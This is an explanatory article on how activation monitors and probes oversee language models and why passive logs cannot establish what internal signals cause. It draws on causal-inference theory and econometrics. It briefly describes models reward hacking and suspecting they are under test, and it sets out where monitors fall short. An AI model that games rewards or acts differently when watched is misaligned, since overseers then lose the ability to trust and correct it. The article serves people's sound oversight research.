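# What Runtime Monitors Can Infer About a Model's Internals Without Intervening

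## What an activation monitor reads, and three kinds of question about it

Activation monitoring oversees a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and software agents, by reading the numbers, called activations, that the model computes internally as it runs. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, describes the more common method, in which one model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. An activation monitor instead reads quantities that the model may never put into words. AISI lists activation probing among the techniques that developers already use.

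An activation monitor usually reads a model's internals without changing them. It can record that some internal quantity rises whenever the model refuses a request or cheats on a test. The quantity may or may not cause that behavior, and an overseer deciding what to fix or retrain often needs to know whether it does. How much passive reading can establish about causes depends on what the monitor reads and which question the overseer asks.

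### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Each block adds its result to the vector it received, and the running sum carried through the layers at each token position is called the residual stream. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. The activation after layer k is aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), where fₖ is the computation in layer k and a₀ is the input. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each of its residual-stream activations holds 8,192 numbers.

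After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next position. Because of the random draw, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that an activation in an upper layer can influence lower layers at later positions only through the text the model writes. A monitor attached to layer 31 of 80 reads what the lower layers have computed so far, but not what the 49 layers above will do with the result.

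### Probes and other readers

The simplest reader is a linear probe, a small classifier with one weight for each number in the activation. It computes a score s = w·a + b, where w is the list of weights, a is the activation and b is a constant. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then turns the score into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of 8,192, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The activation (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which the logistic function converts to 0.88. The activation (0.2, 1.1) scores 0.4 − 1.1 − 0.5 = −1.2, which becomes 0.23. A linear probe's score depends only on the activation's position along the direction of w, so moving at right angles to w doesn't change the score. For example, (2.5, 2.5) also scores 2, the same as (1.5, 0.5).

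To fit a probe, researchers collect activations from texts whose labels they know and adjust w and b until the outputs match the labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the researchers chose layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B by comparing layers on held-out data. Each token in a conversation has its own activation, and the probe has to combine these into one output. Using only the last token worked badly. Averages over all the tokens worked better, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation.

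The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two dangerous conversations score 0.88 and 0.40 and two harmless ones score 0.55 and 0.23, the dangerous conversation scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged more than 0.95 on their development data. But AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, and an operator has to pick one. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best monitor built from a full language model. If 100 conversations in 100,000 were high-stakes, there would be 43 correct alarms and roughly 1,000 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using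 probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

Researchers need labels to fit a probe, but not to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands, and the strength of each direction is called an SAE latent. After training the SAE, researchers look for latents that rise and fall with a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point to a mismatch between finding latents by observation and then using them for interventions, such as adding a latent's direction to the activation (steering) or setting the latent to zero (ablation).

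Other activation readers produce sentences. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to arbitrary questions, including ones unlike those in training. Both train on examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. In this system, built at Anthropic, one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two models are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original closely, and the rebuilt activations recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. The descriptions read well but can contain invented details. For example, the description for a passage about a historical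 dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

### Why monitors in use only watch

The readers described so far do not change the activations they read. Researchers in a laboratory often also edit activations to see what happens, but operators of deployed systems seldom do, for several reasons.

Editing a model's activation changes what the user receives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in a description of the model's activation, converted the difference between the two descriptions into a steering direction, and added it to the activation. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the verses were odd, including one with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Odd wording does little harm in a couplet, but if an edit gave an agent with access to a company's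 files a half-coherent plan, the overseer would have introduced that fault.

Editing activations also takes more computation and labour than reading them. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, which is why McKenzie and colleagues could report that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth of the computation. After an edit, the model has to run all the layers above it on the new values, and measuring the edit's effect requires an unedited run for comparison. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) add in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about model internals, that this work also requires many separate experiments and people to annotate the outputs.

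An edit may not do what its designer intended. Researchers commonly delete a probe's direction from the activations and take an unchanged task score as a sign that the model did not need the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, fitted a new probe after such deletions and recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. The information had survived elsewhere in the activation, so neither a large nor a small drop in performance showed whether the model depended on it. When Jiang erased the information more thoroughly, most of the task performance turned out to depend on some representations that had seemed to have no effect. To draw conclusions from live edits, an operator would first have to validate each type of edit by refitting a probe.

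An overseer outside the company may not be allowed to edit a model's internals at all. External evaluators can often only send prompts and read answers, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Companies have a security reason to limit access, because activations and gradients can help an outsider reconstruct parts of a model. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, which keep the parameters on the developer's servers, could reduce this risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to model internals as highly limited.

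### Four levels of access

For conclusions about causes, a list of what the overseer has is more useful than the standard labels of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, because writers define those labels differently. Charnock and colleagues class observing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a view of some activation patterns as grey-box and the full set, together with the weights, as white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has prompts, serving logs and records of tool use, but nothing from inside the model.

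An overseer with *logged activations from one layer* can run a probe on them and correlate its score with what the model did. The high-stakes probe needs only this level of access.

*Logs from all layers* show the layer at which a property first becomes readable and what else was present in the layers below it. These logs are large. For a 1,000-token conversation, one layer of Llama-3.3-70B fills about 16 megabytes at two bytes per number, and all 80 layers fill about 1.3 gigabytes. They still record only what happened and include no run in which anything was different.

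Someone with the *weights* can do much more. They can replay a recorded prompt on a private copy and edit that copy freely without affecting users. They can also compute gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to a small change in each activation. Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a case they selected after their main analysis. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an observational method ranked first barely changed that probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. A single gradient calculation closely predicted both results. However, gradient estimates can be inaccurate for large edits.

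*Live edits* change the model during actual use, so they also show how the world responds to what the edited model does. A replay shows which command an agent would have issued after an edit, but the log does not contain the reply that a website or a colleague would then have sent.

The same organisation may have different levels of access at different times. A developer investigating its own model has the weights, while a company that rents the model has at most the logs the developer provides.

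### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three kinds and arranged them as the rungs of a ladder. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal, where a model declines a request. Here h is an activation (or a re-expression of it, such as a set of SAE latents) and y is the outcome, with y = 1 when the model refuses.

A question of *association* is whether h helps to predict refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). To answer it, a researcher gathers prompts, records which ones the model refused and fits a probe. If the probe succeeds, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer. According to Joshi and colleagues, this result does not justify claiming that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because the information may be present without any later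 layer using it.

An *intervention* question is about what happens to refusals if someone sets the activation to a chosen value h̃ and lets the rest of the computation run. The researcher compares the resulting refusal rate, written p(y | do(h := h̃)) in Pearl's notation, with the ordinary rate. If the two differ, editing at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. The experiment does not show that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, since another pathway might have the same effect, or that the result carries over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

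A *counterfactual* question concerns one run that has already happened. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds, an investigator might ask which change to the activation would have made the model refuse that prompt on that occasion. Pearl's method has three steps. The investigator infers from the record which unobserved factors shaped the run, sets the activation to its new value, and recomputes the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues note that activation patching, the common technique of copying an activation from one run into another, performs only the second step. For raw activations, someone who holds the weights can probably supply the other two, because the main factor outside the network's own arithmetic is the random draw of each token, and a log can store the result. This is much harder for a concept, such as whether the model took the request to be harmless,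 because there is no agreed account of how such a concept interacts with the rest of the computation. Even a sound answer applies only to a single forward pass (one trip through the layers) and does not extend to other prompts.

Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without any causal meaning, so it reflects loose wording at least as much as error.

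Three terms from causal inference help state the difficulty precisely. An *estimand* is the quantity a study is meant to estimate. How accurately a probe could predict refusal from a layer's activations is one estimand, and how much editing that layer changes refusals is another. A better probe improves the estimate of only the first. An estimand is *identified* when the available data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. A *confounder* is a common cause that makes two quantities vary together even though neither affects the other.

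The probe from the numerical example shows how a confounder blocks identification. Suppose that an early layer registers any mention of a weapon, and that the probe's score further up is 2 on prompts with a weapon and −1.2 on the rest. The model refuses 90% of the weapon prompts and 5% of the others. Two different models fit this record:

- In the first, later layers read the probed direction and refuse because of it. Holding the score at −1.2 on weapon prompts would cut refusals there from 90% to 5%.
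- In the second, the weapon signal reaches the later layers by a separate route and triggers the refusal on its own. The same edit would leave refusals at 90%.

The edit therefore either causes a fall of 85 percentage points or has no effect, and a million more logged prompts of the same kind would not show which. Logs from all layers would include the early weapon signal, but they could not separate its influence from the score's while the two always change together. A modest number of edited runs on an offline copy would show which effect the edit has.

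### What overseers ask monitors to do

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things monitoring should catch. Monitoring for such things involves three different tasks, which are on different rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation.

One is *detecting a state*, which means establishing that something is true of the conversation or the model at this moment. The high-stakes probe does this, as do the probes in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies model internals. Those probes pick up an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, the practice of earning a good score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. Detection relies on an association between the signal and the state, and the main difficulty is getting labels for the state. A person can judge a conversation's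 stakes by reading it, but can't look up whether a model suspected that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect this suspicion, so they had to check their readings indirectly. They found that readings of suspicion were more frequent on test transcripts than on real traffic, and became less frequent when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

*Predicting an act* means flagging it before the model carries it out, whether the act is refusing, deleting a file or sending a message. This is also association, but the signal must arrive early enough for someone to step in. A confounded signal can be good enough for this purpose. The weapon probe predicts refusals equally accurately in both of the models above, so an overseer who only wants the prediction doesn't need to know which model is running. The prediction fails if new traffic breaks the link between the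 score and the act, and the overseer can't foresee that from logs of the old traffic.

*Explaining an act's cause* requires the upper rungs. During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The written descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly described the user as a non-native English speaker, and they mentioned the eventual language well before the switch. One prompt that drew a Russian answer contained the word "vodka". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the switch did not depend on that word. The descriptions then led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. An overseer with only activation logs could have noticed the repeated references to the user's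 native language, but could not have changed the prompt or inspected the training data.

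## Formal results: why watching alone does not fix causal effects

Two models fit the refusal log in the weapon example because the weapon signal and the probe's score always changed together. The same problem occurs in a model with only two activations, where the arithmetic is short enough to show in full.

### Two activations that always move together

Suppose a model computes two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂, and a monitor logs both along with an output y. In every record, h₁ equals h₂ and y is twice their shared value.

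The rules y = h₁ + h₂, y = 2h₁ and y = 5h₁ − 3h₂ all fit these records, although h₂ has no effect on y in the second. The rule y = c·h₁ + (2 − c)·h₂ fits them for any number c, because the terms in c cancel when the two activations are equal.

If someone sets h₁ to 0 and leaves h₂ at 1, the output becomes 2 − c, which is 1 under h₁ + h₂, 0 under 2h₁ and −3 under 5h₁ − 3h₂. Other choices of c give every other number. Collecting more records doesn't help, because each new record also has h₁ = h₂ and so fits every rule.

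The *support* of the data is the set of activation patterns that occur in it. Here the support lies on the diagonal line h₁ = h₂, and the edit moves the activations from (1, 1) to (0, 1), off that line. The *identified set* of an estimand contains all the values that fit the data and the assumptions. For the output after this edit, the identified set contains every real number.

Some effects in this example are identified. If an edit moves both activations from 1 to 3, the output becomes 3c + 3(2 − c) = 6 under every rule. Assumptions can also narrow the identified set without reducing it to a single value. An overseer who already knew that neither weight was larger than 3 in absolute value could conclude that c lies between −1 and 3, so the output after setting h₁ to 0 also lies between −1 and 3.

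The monitor records everything that affects the output here, so a hidden confounder isn't to blame.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The general version of this result uses structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of variables, a function for each variable that computes it from other variables and background randomness, and a probability distribution for that randomness. An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant. A language model's forward pass has this form, with the layers as the functions and the prompt as the external input.

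Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, asked when complete knowledge of one rung of Pearl's ladder settles every question on the next. They say that a rung collapses to the one below if any two models that agree on all the facts on the lower rung must also agree on all the facts on the higher one. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having such a collapse.

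The "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals, because the step from observations to interventions has no exceptions. For every model, there is a second model that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to at least one intervention. If the variables in the first model depend on each other, the second can have a single hidden variable that sets all of them at once. The observations are the same, but in the second model, setting one variable doesn't affect any other.

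If the variables are independent, a rival can contain a causal effect that leaves no trace in the observations. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a treatment and a recovery. Half the patients receive the treatment, half recover, and the two are statistically independent. In one model the treatment does nothing. In the other, two hidden coin flips determine what happens to each patient:

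- The patient receives the treatment if the two flips match.
- The patient recovers if the first flip is heads, and also if the first is tails, the second is heads and the patient has received the treatment.

Without intervention, patients receive the treatment only if their two coin flips match. Patients who flip tails and then heads therefore go untreated and don't recover, and the recovery rate is one half in both the treated and untreated groups. If a doctor treats everyone, these patients recover too, and the overall rate rises to three quarters. Similarly, a probe with an AUROC of 0.5 shows that a linear score doesn't predict refusal, but editing the activation might still change how often the model refuses.

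An association can even have the opposite sign from the effect. In another of their examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet 25% of all patients would survive if doctors gave it to everyone, and 40% would if they gave it to no one. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop. Those people do well on the drug, while it harms everyone else. An overseer who suppresses an internal signal because it accompanies bad behaviour could likewise make the behaviour more common.

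A more powerful monitor trained on the same logs has the same problem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) lists three causal structures that can produce identical data on X and Y: X causes Y, Y causes X, or a third variable causes both. A neural network cannot recover the right one from that data alone, however flexible it is. If X and Y are activations at different depths of one forward pass, the order of the layers rules out one direction of causation, but an earlier layer could still contain a common cause.

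Monitors usually track summaries, such as probe scores or SAE latents, rather than raw activations. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the hierarchy theorem to such summaries. A high-level model that matches all the observed statistics of the system it summarises is almost never guaranteed to match the system's responses to interventions.

Observation alone can miss a lot of information about causal effects. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how many extra bits are needed to specify the effects of all possible interventions after learning everything that observation can reveal. In the family of models it studies, this number grows with the square of the number of variables. An overseer who asks about only one edit needs far fewer bits.

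Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking the theorem as a general impossibility result, and much of their work sets out which causal effects a researcher can calculate from observations together with a causal diagram. The theorem also covers all structural causal models with the same observed variables, including many that look nothing like a neural network. A monitor's operator knows much more about the system than which variables are observed.

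### Edits in a direction that the data never explore

Guo and colleagues prove a result for a setting much closer to a language model. They assume that the researcher has recorded the complete activation at one layer, across all token positions after the first, and that the later layers are a fixed function of it. Any common cause can then affect the later layers only through the recorded activation.

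Let H be that activation and F(H) the output, for example the log-probability of a particular answer. An edit adds a vector Δ(H) to the activation. The estimand is the edit's first-order effect, which is the effect that a straight-line approximation predicts:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Here ∇F(H) is the gradient, the list of slopes of F with respect to each number in the activation. The formula multiplies the edit by the slopes and averages over prompts.

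The result depends on which functions the researcher allows as candidates for F. Guo and colleagues require the class of candidates to contain the true function. Every candidate must be smooth, grow no faster than a polynomial, and have gradients of finite average squared size. Adding a linear function and a constant to any candidate must also give another candidate. Under these assumptions, they prove Proposition 1 as follows.

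1. Take the differences between all pairs of activations in the support, and let V be the set of all directions that can be built from these differences. In the toy model, V contains only the diagonal direction (1, 1).
2. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to V, such as (1, −1) in the toy model.
3. Define a rival function F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁), where x₁ is any activation in the support. The rival is also a candidate, because it differs from F only by a linear function and a constant.
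4. For every observed activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero. The rival gives the same output as F on every record. Every correlation, statistical test and probe coefficient is therefore the same under both.
5. The rival's gradient is ∇F + ζ, so the edit's first-order effect under the rival is α + ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit.
6. If ū lies at least partly outside V, set ζ to t times the outside part. The effect then changes by t times the squared length of that part. Since t can be any number, so can the effect.

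In the toy model, ζ = t(1, −1) adds t to c, so the log determines neither the size nor the sign of the effect. The same shift applies to the full effect of a large edit. Requiring smoother candidates doesn't help either, because adding a linear function leaves the curvature unchanged.

The requirement that linear functions can be added is too permissive for a real language model, because a log-probability can't exceed zero and adding a steep enough linear function would break that limit. The effect therefore can't be any number whatsoever. But this limit comes from the definition of a log-probability, and the monitor's recorded data don't narrow the range any further in the unexplored direction.

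Proposition 1 covers only average edits that lie at least partly outside V. With varied enough traffic, V might include every direction, and then any linear tilt would show up in the log. The effect could still be unidentified if the observed activations lay on a curved surface. Suppose that h₂ equals h₁² on every prompt. The differences between these points span the plane, yet adding t(h₂ − h₁²) to a candidate changes its value on no record and adds t to the effect of raising h₂ by one unit. If the candidates may differ by such curved terms, the log again does not determine the effect.

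A small sample of prompts leaves most activation directions unexplored. A hundred prompts give at most 99 independent differences, while a single residual-stream activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers. In the small groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues analysed, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside V.

### Why a probe's slope can mislead

In practice, researchers often take a regression slope as a rough guide to what an edit would do. They fit the output to a probe's score, then multiply the slope by the amount that the edit would move the score. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, written ρ. Their Theorem 1 splits its difference from the first-order effect exactly:

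ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The *Stein residual* arises when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose an activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output is its cube. The output rises by 2 as the activation rises by 2, so the regression slope is 1. The local slope at each point is 3, so a small edit has three times the effect that the regression implies. The Stein residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activation or, even for a curved function, if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that varies in every direction.

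The *omitted-variable term* arises when other activations vary with the probe's score but stay fixed during the edit. Suppose y = 0.1·h₁ + 2·h₂ and h₂ is on average 0.9 higher for each extra unit of h₁. A regression of y on h₁ alone gives a slope of 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.9. Steering h₁ up by one unit while h₂ stays fixed raises y by only 0.1, so the omitted-variable term is 1.8.

If the monitor also logs h₂, a regression on both activations recovers the true slopes of 0.1 and 2, because the two activations are not perfectly associated. If they have the same spread, an association of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variation in h₁ independent of h₂. At an association of 1, no independent variation remains and the example becomes the toy model.

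A related error occurs when an edit affects token positions that the probe doesn't read. Suppose a probe reads only the last token, and an SAE latent is active only at earlier tokens. The probe-implied change from removing the latent is then zero, even if the model's answer depends heavily on it.

The *edit-gradient covariance* matters for edits that vary from prompt to prompt, as ablations do. Suppose an activation h is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is h²/4. The output is then 0 or 1, so the regression slope is 0.5. Setting the activation to zero lowers the activation by 1 on average, so the probe-implied change in output is −0.5. But the edit is larger where the output is more sensitive to the activation. It subtracts 2 where the local slope is 1 and nothing where the slope is 0, so the first-order effect averages −1. The covariance is zero for steering, which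 adds the same vector on every prompt.

In the ablation example, setting the activation to zero changes the outputs from 0 and 1 to 0 and 0, an average change of −0.5. The regression happens to give the right answer for this full ablation, while the first-order effect is twice as large as the actual change. Theorem 1 defines a probe's error relative to the effect of a small edit, so the effect of a large edit must be calculated or tested separately.

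A passive monitor can't use the theorem to correct its own estimates because each of the three terms depends on gradients, which require the weights and one backward pass per prompt. Someone who has the gradients can calculate the first-order effect directly and use the split to see why the probe missed it. Guo and colleagues found a large gap in all four models they measured.

### Complete logs of a deterministic network

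In most fields, the usual remedy for confounding is adjustment. A researcher who suspects that z affects both h and y compares cases that have the same z but different values of h, and then averages over z:

p(y | do(h)) = Σ p(y | h, z) · p(z), summed over all values of z

This works only if the researcher has recorded enough about the common causes of h and y, and if each value of z occurs with each value of h that the researcher wants to compare. The second condition is called overlap.

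Logs from all layers meet the requirement about common causes better than the data economists usually have. The code shows which computations feed into which, and the log can store the random draw for each token, so no cause inside the computation is hidden.

Overlap, however, fails completely. Because each layer is a fixed function of the one below, the upper layer never varies if a researcher holds the lower layers constant, and there are no two cases to compare. In the weapon example, half of the combinations that the adjustment formula needs are missing:

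| | Probe score 2 | Probe score −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions a weapon | 90% refused | Never occurs |
| Prompt doesn't mention a weapon | Never occurs | 5% refused |

The overseer wants to know what happens to weapon prompts when someone holds the score at −1.2, and no record shows it.

A researcher could instead adjust for less, for instance only for whether the prompt mentions a weapon. In richer data, the score might then vary among the weapon prompts. But that variation would come from something else in the text, such as an aggressive tone, which could also affect refusal by another route. Holding everything upstream constant would remove this confounding, but it would also remove the variation needed to estimate the effect. To avoid both problems, the researcher needs variation that affects the output only through the activation in question, which econometricians call an instrument.

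Near-perfect associations are almost as much of a problem as perfect ones when the outcome is partly random, as a sampled refusal is. If two activations have a correlation of 0.999, separating their linear effects takes about 500 times as many records as if they were uncorrelated.

These difficulties concern edits to part of a layer. If someone instead replaces the whole residual stream at one layer, at every token position, with the residual stream from another logged prompt of the same length, the later layers receive exactly what they received from that other prompt. The log therefore already contains the resulting next-token probabilities, and the effect is identified. But this edit amounts to running the other prompt, so it doesn't isolate the part of the activation that mattered.

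With logs from only one layer, ordinary confounding returns. Many monitors save only the activation at one position, an average over positions, or the probe's score. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer can then be an unlogged confounder. Even a log of the whole layer is incomplete once the model has written another token, because the lower layers at the new position attend to lower-layer results from earlier positions, bypassing the logged layer.

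Determinism helps at the counterfactual level of the causal hierarchy. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, show that fully deterministic models are an exception to the hierarchy theorem, because complete knowledge of their responses to interventions also determines the answer to every counterfactual question. This supports answering such questions about a network by replaying a prompt with its recorded random draws.

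All of these limits apply only to inference from the logs. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who knows a system's mechanisms can answer any causal question about it by simulating them. Someone with the weights can do this for everything that happens inside the network.

### A minimum error that more data cannot reduce

If several causal models fit a log equally well, an overseer could still pick one without knowing whether it is right. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wrong the chosen model can be, measured mainly by the share of allowed interventions whose outcome it predicts incorrectly.

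Suppose models A and B both fit the log but disagree on 40% of the interventions. The overseer's method uses only the log, so it gives the same answer whether A or B is true. On every intervention where A and B disagree, that answer must be wrong for at least one of them. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 40%, so at least one of them is 20% or more. In general, the worst-case error of any method that only observes is at least half of the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this the observational floor.

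The floor holds even when the researcher already knows which variables feed into which. In the basic setting, every variable is binary, and the only unknown is what each mechanism outputs for each combination of its inputs. If ten combinations are missing from noise-free data, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models fit it perfectly. More data eventually fills in combinations that are merely rare, but not those that can't occur in normal operation, like the empty cells in the weapon table.

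Khanzadeh and colleagues also measured the problem in small image classifiers. Each image contained three handwritten digits. One digit, the pointer, determined whether the left or right digit counted, and the correct label was 1 if the selected digit was at least 5. Large digits were always close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could use either shape or colour. After training on up to 60,000 images, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers recoloured or swapped a single digit, the networks disagreed with the shape-based answer in 26% of cases, because they had learned to use colour.

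An auditor who only observes such images cannot guarantee an average error below 0.16 in output probability, because any report will be wrong by at least that much for some network that fits the log. The auditor might still guess correctly, but no number of further images of the same kind would confirm the guess. Adding a little independent variation to the training data greatly reduced the networks' error on edited images. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, that error fell to 3% as the training set grew.

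Interventions can also reduce the error. Khanzadeh and colleagues designed a procedure that repeatedly makes an edit whose result the remaining candidate models disagree about, then discards the candidates that predicted it wrongly. It stops when the remaining candidates' predictions differ by no more than a small tolerance for every allowed edit. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image when only modest changes were allowed. Whenever the true model was among the candidates, those that remained at the end predicted the result of every allowed edit to within the tolerance.

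The guarantee can fail without warning if the true model is not a candidate. Some of the networks bypassed an internal unit that all the candidates relied on. When the procedure could edit that unit and make larger changes, 97% of its runs on these networks ended with a false guarantee. The unit did the same thing in every candidate, so the procedure never tested it. Twenty extra edits chosen at random exposed 69% of the false guarantees. These networks also had one readable internal unit for each digit, whereas a researcher studying a language model would first have to find which directions correspond to which concepts.

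### Assumptions that make effects identifiable

Bareinboim and colleagues quote a saying from the field, "no causes in, no causes out", which means that a researcher has to add causal assumptions to draw a causal conclusion from observations. Several kinds of assumptions are strong enough, but they differ in how well they suit a network's logs.

One option is to assume a particular form for the functions. Ibeling and Icard cite a result that if every function is linear and every variable has its own independent, non-Gaussian noise, observational data determine the entire causal model. The activations inside a forward pass have no such noise, since the layers below determine them exactly. Linearity alone is not enough, because the rules in the toy model are all linear and still predict different results for the edit.

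Guo and colleagues describe another option that allows F to be curved. If the activations are Gaussian and vary in every direction, regressing the output on the complete activation gives the average gradient, which is enough to calculate the first-order effect of any steering edit from logs alone. However, at 8,192 numbers per token, a 1,000-token conversation has about 8 million numbers at one layer, so the researcher would need more than 8 million conversations of that length. Real activations would also have to be close to Gaussian, which the architecture does not ensure.

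A causal diagram is a weaker assumption, but it can still be enough to determine particular effects if the necessary combinations occur in the data. Limits on how strongly the output can respond are an even weaker assumption and, as in the toy model, give a range of possible effects instead of a single value. That range can be enough for a decision if it lies entirely on one side of zero.

Operators can also widen the variation in the data. Joshi and colleagues discuss sparse shift autoencoders, a kind of SAE trained on pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, it can't separate them. An operator can fix this by writing new prompts in which the two change separately. This requires no intervention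 on the model's activations, although choosing the prompts is itself an intervention on the inputs.

When logs leave a causal effect undetermined, they also can't confirm an assumption that would determine it. In Guo and colleagues' proof, F and the alternatives to it produce identical records, so no record supports an assumption that excludes the alternatives. Ibeling and Icard prove a similar result one level up the causal hierarchy. Even unlimited ideal experiments can't statistically confirm an assumption that would settle all counterfactuals. Operators can verify some assumptions by other means, such as reading the code to confirm the order of the layers.

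Operators can also check the logs for missing variation before relying on them. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting how much of a proposed edit lies outside the directions in which the observed activations vary. This calculation uses the activations and the proposed edit but no gradients, so an operator with only logs can do it.

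## Econometric designs: finding causes in data nobody experimented on

Economists can seldom set wages or interest rates at random, so they have had to work out when ordinary records can answer a causal question. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Trygve Haavelmo (1944) distinguished the experiments economists would like to make, with outside influences removed, from those that nature makes and "which we merely watch as passive observers". Many economic theories, especially the deeper ones, concern the first kind, while most economic data come from the second. Haavelmo compared testing such theories with such data to using measurements of stones dropped through air to test the law for bodies falling in a vacuum, which would first require calculating the air resistance and removing its effect.

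Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, reports that economists widely regard the monograph as the founding document of modern econometrics but disagree about its significance. Kawalec summarises Pearl's reading, in which an equation in an economic model describes a hypothetical experiment. On this reading, the toy model's rule y = 2h₁ means that y would be 6 if someone set h₁ to 3, not just that y is 6 in the records where h₁ is 3.

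Later economists developed research designs for finding unplanned events in existing data that come close to being experiments. An overseer with activation logs can try the same designs. Several work well on a deployed AI system, but they mostly measure the effect of something other than an activation.

### Adjustment for recorded confounders

The simplest design is adjustment, which compares cases with the same recorded background. It fails for complete logs of a deterministic network because they have no overlap, as the empty cells in the weapon table showed.

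Researchers who study how texts affect readers have the same problem. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) discusses the effect of a polite tone. The text determines the tone, so after adjusting for the whole text, there are no matching texts with different tones to compare.

*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) gives an upper bound on the share of records where treated and untreated cases can still be compared. Let t be 1 when the treatment, such as a polite tone, is present and 0 when absent, and let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could reach in predicting t from the adjustment variables. Then the probability that t = 1, given those variables, lies between α and 1 − α in at most a fraction R/α of the records. If a classifier predicts t with 1% error, at most 10% of the records have a probability between 0.1 and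 0.9. An operator could run this check on activation logs by training a classifier to predict the suspected signal from the activations to be adjusted for.

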